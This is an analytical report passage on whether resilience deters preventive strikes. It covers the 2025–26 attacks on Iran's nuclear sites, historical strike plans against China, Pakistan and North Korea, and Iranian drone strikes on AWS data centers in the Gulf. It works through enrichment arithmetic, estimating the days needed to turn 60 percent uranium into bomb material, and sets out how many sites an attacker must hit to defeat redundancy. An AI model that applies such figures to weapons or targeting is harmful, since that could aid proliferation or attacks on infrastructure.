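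His warnings did affect the United States. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes deep concern in Washington that an Israeli attack could start a regional war. In 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching at Fordow and to give up most of its centrifuges and enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019.

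### The bombing of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement. Iran responded that day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its officials said was in a secure place. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel attacked that morning. Israel had been preparing for months, so the announcement can't have caused the attack, and it came too late to prevent it.

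Israeli aircraft destroyed the above-ground pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the electricity supply for the main halls. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the sudden loss of power had badly damaged the underground centrifuges. Fordow was out of Israel's reach, as Barak had predicted.

The United States had been preparing for Fordow since 2009. According to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two American analysts spent 15 years studying the site (ABC News, 2025). They examined the mountain's geology, the ventilation shafts, the electrical systems and everything that went in or came out, and realized that the United States had no suitable weapon.

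The weapon eventually used against Fordow was the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed to penetrate deep underground before exploding. Work on it had started several years before anyone announced the plant's existence, but the Pentagon sped it up after the announcement. In 2012 the Pentagon asked Congress for money to make the bomb penetrate deeper.

On June 22, B-2 bombers dropped 14 of these bombs. Twelve hit Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts, according to Good Morning America (2025). Iran had spent several days putting concrete caps on the shafts, but Janes quotes Caine as saying that American intelligence knew how thick each cap was. The first bomb at each shaft removed the cap and the next ones went down the open shaft, so they didn't have to break through 300 feet of rock. Iran couldn't seal the shafts permanently and keep the plant running, because a centrifuge plant needs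 air.

The other two bombs hit Natanz. The United States struck Isfahan with cruise missiles from a submarine. CNN reported that Caine told senators the tunnels there were too deep for the GBU-57 to be effective.

### How long the strikes delayed Iran

Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program. A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested they had set it back by only months, though CBS News (2025) notes that officials called the assessment preliminary. Other official estimates followed within two weeks.

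| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Program set back by months |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | Program set back by one to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Ability to make weapons set back by many years |

Assessments of the strikes partly disagree because they measure different things. Iran could restart a few centrifuges long before it could rebuild its nuclear industry. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by Albright's institute that the attacks knocked out nearly all the centrifuges at the three sites, leaving no identifiable way to make weapon-grade uranium there. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, adds that satellite images showed the destruction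 of plants that prepared uranium for enrichment and plants that turned it into metal, another step in making a bomb.

But the enriched uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. When the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

The separative work formula from the Yongbyon example shows why that matters. Making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,050 units of separative work from natural uranium. It takes about 56 units if the plant starts with 60 percent uranium and leaves waste at 20 percent.

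At 4 units a year per machine, a cascade of about 340 centrifuges, like the one North Korea may have hidden before 2010, would need more than three and a half years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting with Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, it would need about 15 days, and it could turn the whole stockpile into material for ten bombs in about five months. These figures exclude the time needed to set up the cascade, make the metal and build a working weapon, any of which could take longer than the enrichment.

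So an attacker could destroy 22,000 centrifuges and still have to worry about a few hundred in a building nobody had found. The June strikes were very successful at reducing industrial capacity, but they did much less to eliminate the risk of a small, fast effort to build a bomb.

### The war that began in February 2026

Before June 2025, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. Afterward, Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. In a February 2, 2026 letter, it said normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while threats continued. Iran had reason to worry about giving attackers more information, but its refusal also prevented it from proving that any of the uranium was still under control.

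The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated February 27, describes regular vehicle traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Satellite images also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency couldn't tell what it was for. American and Iranian negotiators had met on February 26, with Grossi attending, and technical talks were due to start the following week, but the United States and Israel attacked on February 28.

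Inspectors could see only limited damage to Iran's nuclear sites in satellite images. It included damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 meters from the power reactor at Bushehr, as well as severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) says that three months of war had produced no major changes in the IAEA's assessment. That was partly because the agency had so little access, and partly because the main enrichment plants were already wrecked, which left attackers fewer targets they could both find and reach.

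Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who thought in August that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs. Its Hebrew coverage, *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), adds that American intelligence believed Iran could still reach the uranium stored at Isfahan, and that some specialists thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

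In June the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. Iran's security chief still insisted that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

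By November, Iran still hadn't diluted the uranium under inspection. In a confidential report, the IAEA admitted that it didn't know the exact location of the enrichment plant Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held any nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Diplomats believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Trump was then suggesting that talks could avert another major round of fighting (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

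### Pickaxe Mountain

Much of the argument in 2026 was about Pickaxe Mountain, a site about a mile south of Natanz that neither bombing campaign had hit. Iran put a replacement there for the assembly hall it lost in 2020, and says the site is for making centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies suspect that it also contains an enrichment plant, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. The brief describes the site as deeper than Fordow and possibly impervious to air strikes.

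After the June 2025 bombing, construction at the mountain facilities south of Natanz continued but didn't at first speed up. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, thought Iran's main choices were to gather its surviving equipment and uranium there or to rebuild slowly. Gathering them would expose them to attack while Iran dug them out and moved them, even if bombs couldn't reach the site itself.

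*Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Iran had fortified two tunnel entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, and that a senior official, Ali Larijani, confirmed the site was in use. The satellite analyst Joseph Bermudez found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time (*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that images showed no restoration work at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. Iran seemed to be putting its effort into Pickaxe Mountain, the deeper site.

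Reports about what is inside are much less certain. Ynet (2026) says that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there. Satellite images can't confirm that, for the same reason they didn't show the machines at Yongbyon. Pezeshkian said that satellite images weren't enough to show what was happening at Pickaxe and called for inspectors. CSIS, the think tank where Bermudez works, pointed out that Iran was keeping inspectors out.

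### Why visible resilience didn't prevent the attacks

The program may not have been resilient enough. At Fordow, Iran had relied on rock that attackers could bypass through the ventilation shafts, and at Natanz the underground halls depended on electrical equipment on the surface. The United States had years to find these weaknesses because it knew where the plants were. The tunnels at Isfahan did better. Caine's remark suggests that the United States didn't try its largest bomb there because the tunnels were too deep.

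This explains the June 2025 attack fairly well but the February 2026 attack less well. By then the attackers had seen that a very large raid left Iran with most of what it needed for a quick attempt at a bomb, and they attacked again. The low risk of losses helps to explain why. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense in October 2024, and in June 2025 neither attacker lost a crewed aircraft. In the invented example from the opening section, a one-year delay is worth 10, which doesn't justify a strike with losses of 30 but easily justifies one with losses of 5. A resilient program can therefore lose its protection when the attacker's losses fall, even if the program is no easier to destroy.

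The 2026 war was more damaging. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf. If Iran's resilience now seems more likely to discourage strikes, one reason may be that Iran can do this kind of damage.

Another possibility is that the attackers didn't believe Iran was resilient, though there is little sign of this among the specialists. Barak called Fordow indestructible by conventional means, American analysts studied it for 15 years, and the Defense Intelligence Agency expected only a short delay even after the bombing. Leaders may have believed something different from their agencies. Trump claimed obliteration after the strikes, when he had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the claim is weak evidence of what he expected beforehand. But in October 2026 he was still saying that Iran's nuclear material was "buried under millions of tons of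 mountain," according to The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026). He took this to mean that Iran couldn't reach the uranium, although Iran could describe the same uranium as safe from bombs.

He also spoke as if the United States could keep destroying whatever Iran rebuilt. "Every time we hear about it, we blow it up," he said in July, according to The News International's *Trump says the US could strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain ‘relatively soon’* (2026). A rival who expects to strike repeatedly doesn't need any one strike to cause a long delay. Iran's promise to build a thousand new sites would do little to deter such a rival unless Iran can hide them.

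Iran's defenses may also have provoked its attackers, making them hurry or build heavier weapons. The evidence for heavier weapons is strong. Fordow led the Pentagon to speed up and improve the GBU-57, and Pickaxe seems to be having the same effect. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has rushed to test munitions that may penetrate deeper.

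The evidence that growing resilience hastens an attack is mixed. Barak's argument for attacking before Fordow became immune is one of the clearest public examples of closing-window reasoning, but Israel did not attack until more than a decade after his deadline, when Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent and was less able to retaliate. Iran's growing resilience made the argument for a strike more urgent in 2012 but was not enough to cause one.

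Pickaxe Mountain poses the same problem for the United States that Fordow once posed for Israel. In July 2026, *Israeli assessment* (Israel National News, 2026) reported an Israeli view that the United States couldn't destroy the complex, which already contained the components for an enrichment plant. Trump threatened to strike it that month and was still threatening to do so in October, when he ruled out using a nuclear weapon. The mountain's depth may have discouraged him, but he may also have delayed because of the talks with Iran, American politics or the wait for a better bomb. If he was waiting for the bomb, Iran has only gained time.

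## Which nuclear programs were attacked and which were spared

Iran had several known nuclear sites, including one deep inside a mountain, and its enemies bombed them. In 1994, North Korea's plutonium program depended on a few surface buildings at Yongbyon, which nobody bombed. From these two cases alone, resilience looks useless or even counterproductive as a deterrent. A longer list of cases shows more about what attackers cared about, but it is a limited test of whether resilience deters them.

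### What predicted an attack between 1941 and 2000

After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began listing every known attack since 1941 on another country's nuclear facilities. They also recorded cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but didn't. Their paper *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) used the cases up to 2000 to test what led states to attack or seriously consider it.

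They studied only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. That excludes the strike on China that the Soviet Union considered in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. It would also exclude North Korea's 2010 reveal of its Yongbyon centrifuge plant, even if the data extended to that year.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programs since 1941, most of them during wars. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made the heavy water German scientists needed for their reactor work. Allied bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and when Germany tried to ship the heavy water to safety, saboteurs sank the ferry. In the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. In January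 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to target a country's nuclear program if the two countries had earlier been in violent conflict, if the target country's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. They found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they fear a rival's bomb enough.

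In a later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) say that governments were much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies, but that an actual attack typically required a history of violent conflict. They counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and Israel had already fought both countries.

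FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, reports that in 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code for the result on violent conflict and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Researchers can't determine which events belong in the data by rerunning the code. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, counts the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and invasion in 2003 as peacetime attacks. Adding them to Israel's two raids doubles the total. With so few events, one scholar's view of whether the United States and Iraq were at peace in 1998 could change a result.

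### What the statistics miss about resilience

None of the three predictors measures how hard a program would be to destroy. In his own chapter, Fuhrmann argues that having more sites should discourage an attack because it lowers the chance of success. The programs in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one facility, while an attacker might have to destroy half a dozen in Iran. But he concedes in a note that many of the factors he raises alongside the perceived threat, such as the odds of success and the downsides of attacking, were statistically insignificant.

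That is only weak evidence that resilience doesn't deter strikes. With so few attacks, a test can easily miss a fairly large effect. The number of sites is also a crude measure of resilience, because it doesn't show whether one site could replace another or whether the attacker knew about them all. And if a government plans a strike but gives up because too much would survive, resilience has worked. A test that groups serious plans with attacks still counts that program as a target.

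The evidence that long target lists make attacks fail is better than the evidence that they deter attackers. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, lists nine attacks or campaigns and judges that the attackers destroyed their targets in six. He names a short target list and confidence in intelligence among the conditions for success. An attacker who understood this should hesitate before bombing a dispersed program, but Malin's list doesn't show that any did.

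In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran and thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Iran's program was also spread out and might include secret sites, and Iran had the people to rebuild it quickly.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 weaken the second argument more than the first. Israel and Iran struck each other's territory directly in April and October 2024, so by June 2025 they had a history of violent conflict. Iran's program was at least as dispersed as it had been in 2012, but it was attacked anyway.

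### Power and patrons

In *Unfair Fights*, the political scientist Robert Schub examines a different predictor, the gap in power between the two sides. In the standard bargaining model, a declining state's decision to attack depends on how much power is about to shift, not on who is stronger to begin with. Schub argues that a much stronger state should be willing to fight over a smaller shift, because war with a weak country would do it less harm and the outcome is more certain.

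He tested this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programs. The estimated chance of preventive conflict rose from 16 percent when rivals were nearly equal, like Egypt and Iraq, to about 37 percent when they were as unequal as the United States and Iraq.

This seems to clash with the finding that retaliation doesn't deter because the two studies measure different things. Schub counts preventive conflict in general, not just attacks on nuclear sites, and measures power by military spending. That measure would make North Korea look like an easy target in 1994 because it leaves out how close North Korean artillery was to Seoul.

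The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to appear in either dataset. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park argues that the nuclear balance between patrons such as the United States and Russia kept the wars of 2025 from becoming global but left room for brutal conventional fighting. If Park is right, a country without nuclear weapons can't count on a nuclear-armed patron to prevent air strikes on its territory.

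### American plans against China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy badly wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, and at times he thought it might be easy. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud about sending an anonymous airplane to take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple." Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote the remark and use declassified documents to show that his officials started contingency plans for air attacks, explored a commando raid with Taiwan's government, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviets weren't interested.

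Robert Johnson, a China expert at the State Department, examined the options in a secret paper of April 14, 1964, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. Johnson (1964) assumed that American aircraft could knock out the two known production sites, which he listed as a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, without using nuclear weapons.

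But two other areas might contain plutonium facilities. American cameras would soon have photographed the whole country, but analysts could still miss something as small as a reactor. Johnson thought an attack would stop production for four or five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to bomb the rebuilt plants under worse conditions. A longer delay would require destroying research laboratories, which photographs couldn't identify, and probably killing the scientists.

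He also thought China might announce afterward that it could still make weapons, "seeking to demonstrate the futility" of the attack. After a covert raid, it might instead say nothing and make superficial repairs, so that the Americans couldn't tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked.

Johnson was right to doubt the target list. By Burr and Richelson's account, Baotou was a plant for processing uranium, and the Chinese were building their plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. Burr writes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that American analysts didn't know the Lanzhou plant was already making weapons-grade uranium. They expected a plutonium bomb, but China's first bomb, tested on October 16, 1964, used uranium. A raid on both known sites would have hit Lanzhou, the plant that mattered most, but largely by luck.

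So doubt about what would survive counted against an attack. China had created that doubt by keeping quiet, without showing anyone a spare plant. But Johnson's main reason, and the first conclusion in his paper, was that a Chinese bomb wouldn't matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan, though he thought the Soviet Union very unlikely to respond with force to a conventional attack limited to nuclear sites.

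On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers provisionally ruled out a strike on China's nuclear program. Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. Some advisers had been tempted. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

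In December, after the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Robert Johnson had underestimated the value of an attack, which he said might discourage other countries from building bombs. Rathjens was assisting a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, who had given the 1961 speech about American missiles. The committee considered recommending an attack but left that recommendation out of its report.

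### Indian and Israeli interest in Kahuta

Pakistan's enrichment plant was at Kahuta. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sought to destroy it in 1982 and 1984 in a joint operation with Israel, and that her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, did so again in 1986 and 1987. Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike, then called it off at the last minute.

According to Fuhrmann, one reason India held back was that its officials expected international condemnation. This fits poorly with the statistical finding that condemnation doesn't matter, though it is also an easier reason to admit than fear of Pakistan. Pakistani officials were considering attacks on India's nuclear installations in 1984, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have started a war.

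Pakistan also had some protection against an American attack, because the United States needed its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Bélanger's table lists an American plan to attack Pakistan's program earlier that year.

The sources for India's plans are mostly later books by scholars and journalists, so they are weaker evidence of motive than the American files on China. None of the reasons Fuhrmann gives for India's restraint concerns a second enrichment plant or Pakistan's ability to rebuild.

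### American plans against Yongbyon in 1994

The crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities in North Korea's nuclear records and the agency sought special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it."

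The United States decided against bombing Yongbyon partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Yongbyon was about as easy to bomb as Osirak had been, but North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. This is therefore the clearest case in which the threat of retaliation protected a vulnerable program. The United States also had less reason to strike after October 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production, because the freeze achieved much of what the United States could have hoped to gain from bombing.

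### Seven programs compared

The entries in the table describe each program when a rival attacked it or thought about doing so.

| Program | Publicly known or secret | Key sites | Visibly hardened | Able to retaliate or protected by a patron | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Existence suspected, most sites secret | Several | No | Yes, against Taiwan | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Known and inspected | One | Barely | Weakly | Yes |
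| Pakistan, 1980s | Known | One | Not known to be | Yes, and American support | No |
| Iraq, 1991 | Mostly secret | Several | Mostly hidden instead | Weakly | Yes, in a wider war |
| North Korea, 1994 | Known | One | No | Yes, against Seoul | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Secret until Israel found it | One | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Known | Several | Yes | Weakened by 2025 | Yes |

Neither publicity nor the number of key sites distinguishes the attacked programs from the spared ones. Rivals attacked two of the four publicly known programs and two of the three that were wholly or mostly secret. They attacked two of the three programs with several key sites and two of the four with only one. Iran's was the only program with major visible hardening, and its enemies attacked it twice.

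The owner's ability to retaliate fits the outcome in all seven cases. The three programs whose owners could hit back hard, or at something the attacker cared about, were spared, and the other four were not. The chance of picking exactly those three programs at random from the seven is 1 in 35.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is easy to judge a country's power to retaliate by whether it was attacked. Iran, for example, fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025, so a reader could reasonably move it to the "yes" group, and the fit would no longer be perfect. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) reduces this problem in judging patrons by looking at which side each nuclear power took in earlier crises, but the table follows no such rule.

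Even so, retaliation explains the contrast between Osirak and Yongbyon better than resilience does, since both sites were known and vulnerable. This fits Schub's result better than Fuhrmann and Kreps's. The two results may differ partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps count the American planning of 1994 as serious consideration of an attack, even though the threat to Seoul may have helped prevent that attack.

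### Why resilience is hard to find in the record

A cabinet may never discuss attacking a nuclear program that looks too hard to destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 programs are vulnerable and 20 are resilient, and that all of them have hostile rivals.

| | Vulnerable programs | Resilient programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 20 |
| Rival seriously considers attacking | 10 | 2 |
| Rival attacks | 5 | 1 |

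Resilience has cut the chance of being attacked from 25 percent to 5 percent. A historian who studies only the 12 serious plans may conclude that it makes no difference, because half the plans in each group led to an attack. The seven programs above could mislead readers in the same way, since all seven were chosen because somebody attacked them or planned to.

Adding every program that nobody attacked wouldn't solve the problem. Bélanger's table covers 25 countries and shows American attack plans against only 7. The other 18 include Britain, Sweden and Australia, which were safe because the United States had no wish to bomb them. A fair test would compare resilient and vulnerable programs that faced equally hostile rivals, and there have been few such programs.

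Secrecy about abandoned plans shortens the list further. As late as 1988, Bundy described the discussions about China as just talk. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities in his journal entry for June 21, 1963. The State Department's official history left the passage out, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Historians know far less about what Indian and Israeli leaders considered and then abandoned.

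Hardening may also seem to make attacks more likely because countries tend to harden programs they already expect to be attacked. Iran said it built Fordow because of threats against Natanz. Hardened programs could therefore be attacked more often than others even if hardening reduced the risk.

None of the six governments in the table chose to reveal a resilient program while it had little power to retaliate, which would be the most direct test of whether revealing resilience deters strikes. Iran came closest, but it admitted to Fordow only after foreign agencies had found the site. Iraq kept its second enrichment plant secret, and North Korea already had bombs when it showed its centrifuges in 2010.

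Without such a case, Robert Johnson's paper is better evidence than any count of attacks, because it shows how an official in the country considering an attack estimated what would survive. Johnson took the possibility of hidden sites and rebuilding seriously, but he was already inclined to think the target wasn't worth attacking.

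## Cloud data centers struck in the Gulf in 2026

Companies that sell computing are more open about resilience than the governments in those seven cases, because customers want to know that a service will stay up. For years Amazon had publicly described how its data centers would keep working if one failed, though it had accidents in mind. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone soon damaged a site in Bahrain.

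### What the drones hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. It opened data centers in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022. In its first account of the attack, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS said that "objects" had struck a UAE data center, "creating sparks and fire." The data center was hit at about 4:30 p.m. local time, and firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. Customers reported outages at a second UAE site the same day, and the Bahrain site began to fail the next morning.

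AWS at first described the trouble in Bahrain as a local power problem. Within a day it confirmed the drone strikes, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log. Drones hit the two UAE sites directly, and another struck near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places water from fire suppression caused further damage.

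The failures affected rented servers, file storage, databases and the website customers use to manage them. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem among the businesses that had outages. Some customers couldn't legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

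Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The US military ran some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Kahn adds that it wasn't known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

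Two analysts at RUSI, a British defense think tank, consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular sites did military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, warn companies that help the US military, and make ordinary people feel the war when their payments stopped working.

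If they are right, this wasn't a preventive strike, and the rule about years of delay doesn't apply. A few days of failed bank payments would have counted as success even if every customer eventually recovered, so better backups would have done little to discourage the attack.

### How availability zones work

AWS divides its data centers into regions, and each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Zones in the same region are kept apart, by up to about 100 kilometers, so that a single flood or fire shouldn't reach two of them. The UAE and Bahrain regions had three zones each.

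Suppose a bank in Dubai records a payment in a database that uses two zones. The database writes the payment in the first zone, copies it to the second, and confirms the payment to the bank only after the second zone acknowledges the copy. If the first zone catches fire a second later, the second already has the record and can take over.

The zones have to be fairly close together because of this waiting. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometers apart takes at least 1 millisecond. When AWS opened the UAE region, it put the delay between the UAE and Ireland at 127 milliseconds. A database that waited that long to confirm every payment would be much slower.

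AWS used the zones to promote both regions. It said the UAE zones were far enough apart "to reduce the risk of a single event" affecting the whole region. In *Now Open*, its announcement for Bahrain, AWS said three zones would let organizations meet their disaster recovery requirements. Its technical description lists power cuts, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods among the disasters it designs for, but does not list attacks.

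### Why losing two zones was so much worse than losing one

The design depends on zones failing independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each zone has a 1 percent chance of being out of action on a given day, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that at least two of the three are out is then

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Now suppose that an enemy fires at all three and has a 60 percent chance of disabling each one. The same calculation gives

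3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 0.65

A service that needs two working zones would then have a 65 percent chance of failing, slightly higher than the 60 percent for a service in a single zone. Redundancy that works very well against accidents can be useless against an enemy with enough weapons to attack every copy. Iran had plenty of weapons. Baxtel, which covers the data center industry, cites the UAE defense ministry's count of 137 missiles and 209 drones on the day before the first Amazon site caught fire.

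Amazon's main storage service, S3, keeps data in at least three zones, and AWS designed it to survive the loss of one. According to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026), S3 kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power, but began failing at a high rate once the second zone also had problems. The third zone was still running, but some of its services depended on the other two.

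Amazon had published this limit, so anyone who read its documentation could have worked out that a second hit would do far more harm than the first. There is no sign that Iran used this information to choose its targets. But a state that described its AI infrastructure in the same detail would tell a rival how many sites to destroy.

The surviving zones also need enough spare machines to take over the work. Suppose a customer needs 90 servers at its busiest hour and spreads them evenly over three zones.

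| Zones the customer can lose without slowing down | Servers in each zone | Total servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 |
| One | 45 | 135 |
| Two | 90 | 270 |

Preparing to lose one zone costs 1.5 times as much as having no spare servers. Preparing to lose two costs three times as much as having no spares, and few customers would pay that to guard against accidents. A customer that had prepared to lose one zone but lost two would have 45 of the 90 servers it needed.

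### Six months without a recovery

AWS had trouble judging its own ability to recover. On the morning of March 2, it expected repairs in Bahrain to take "many hours," and later that day "at least a day." More than six months later, it gave up on restoring anything stored only in that region. Rivals may suspect a government of bluffing about how fast it can rebuild, but the government may also be honestly mistaken.

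AWS warned its Bahrain customers in March to move, after the first zone was damaged. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the region again, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). In a statement carried by Sentivel, AWS says that the region became unavailable in April, when it lost a second zone, but that most customers had left by then.

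In July, after the fighting resumed, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that nobody had independently confirmed the claim and that Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline. Three days later the Guard said it had destroyed what was left of the site, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If these claims are true, Iran fired missiles at buildings that no longer served anyone, which makes sense as punishment but would have interrupted very little computing.

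On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, according to the statement on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. In March, it had described one of them as operating normally.

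By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening. Copies in distant countries had provided the protection against the war that the zones had not.

### How the UAE changed its AI plans

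The UAE was also building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which is much more like a national AI program than the data centers that were struck. OpenAI and other American companies are backing the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

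The cluster's location wasn't public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters, whose report appears in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site was near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had targeted during the war. The cluster could therefore no longer rely on secrecy for protection, even before any of it was due to open.

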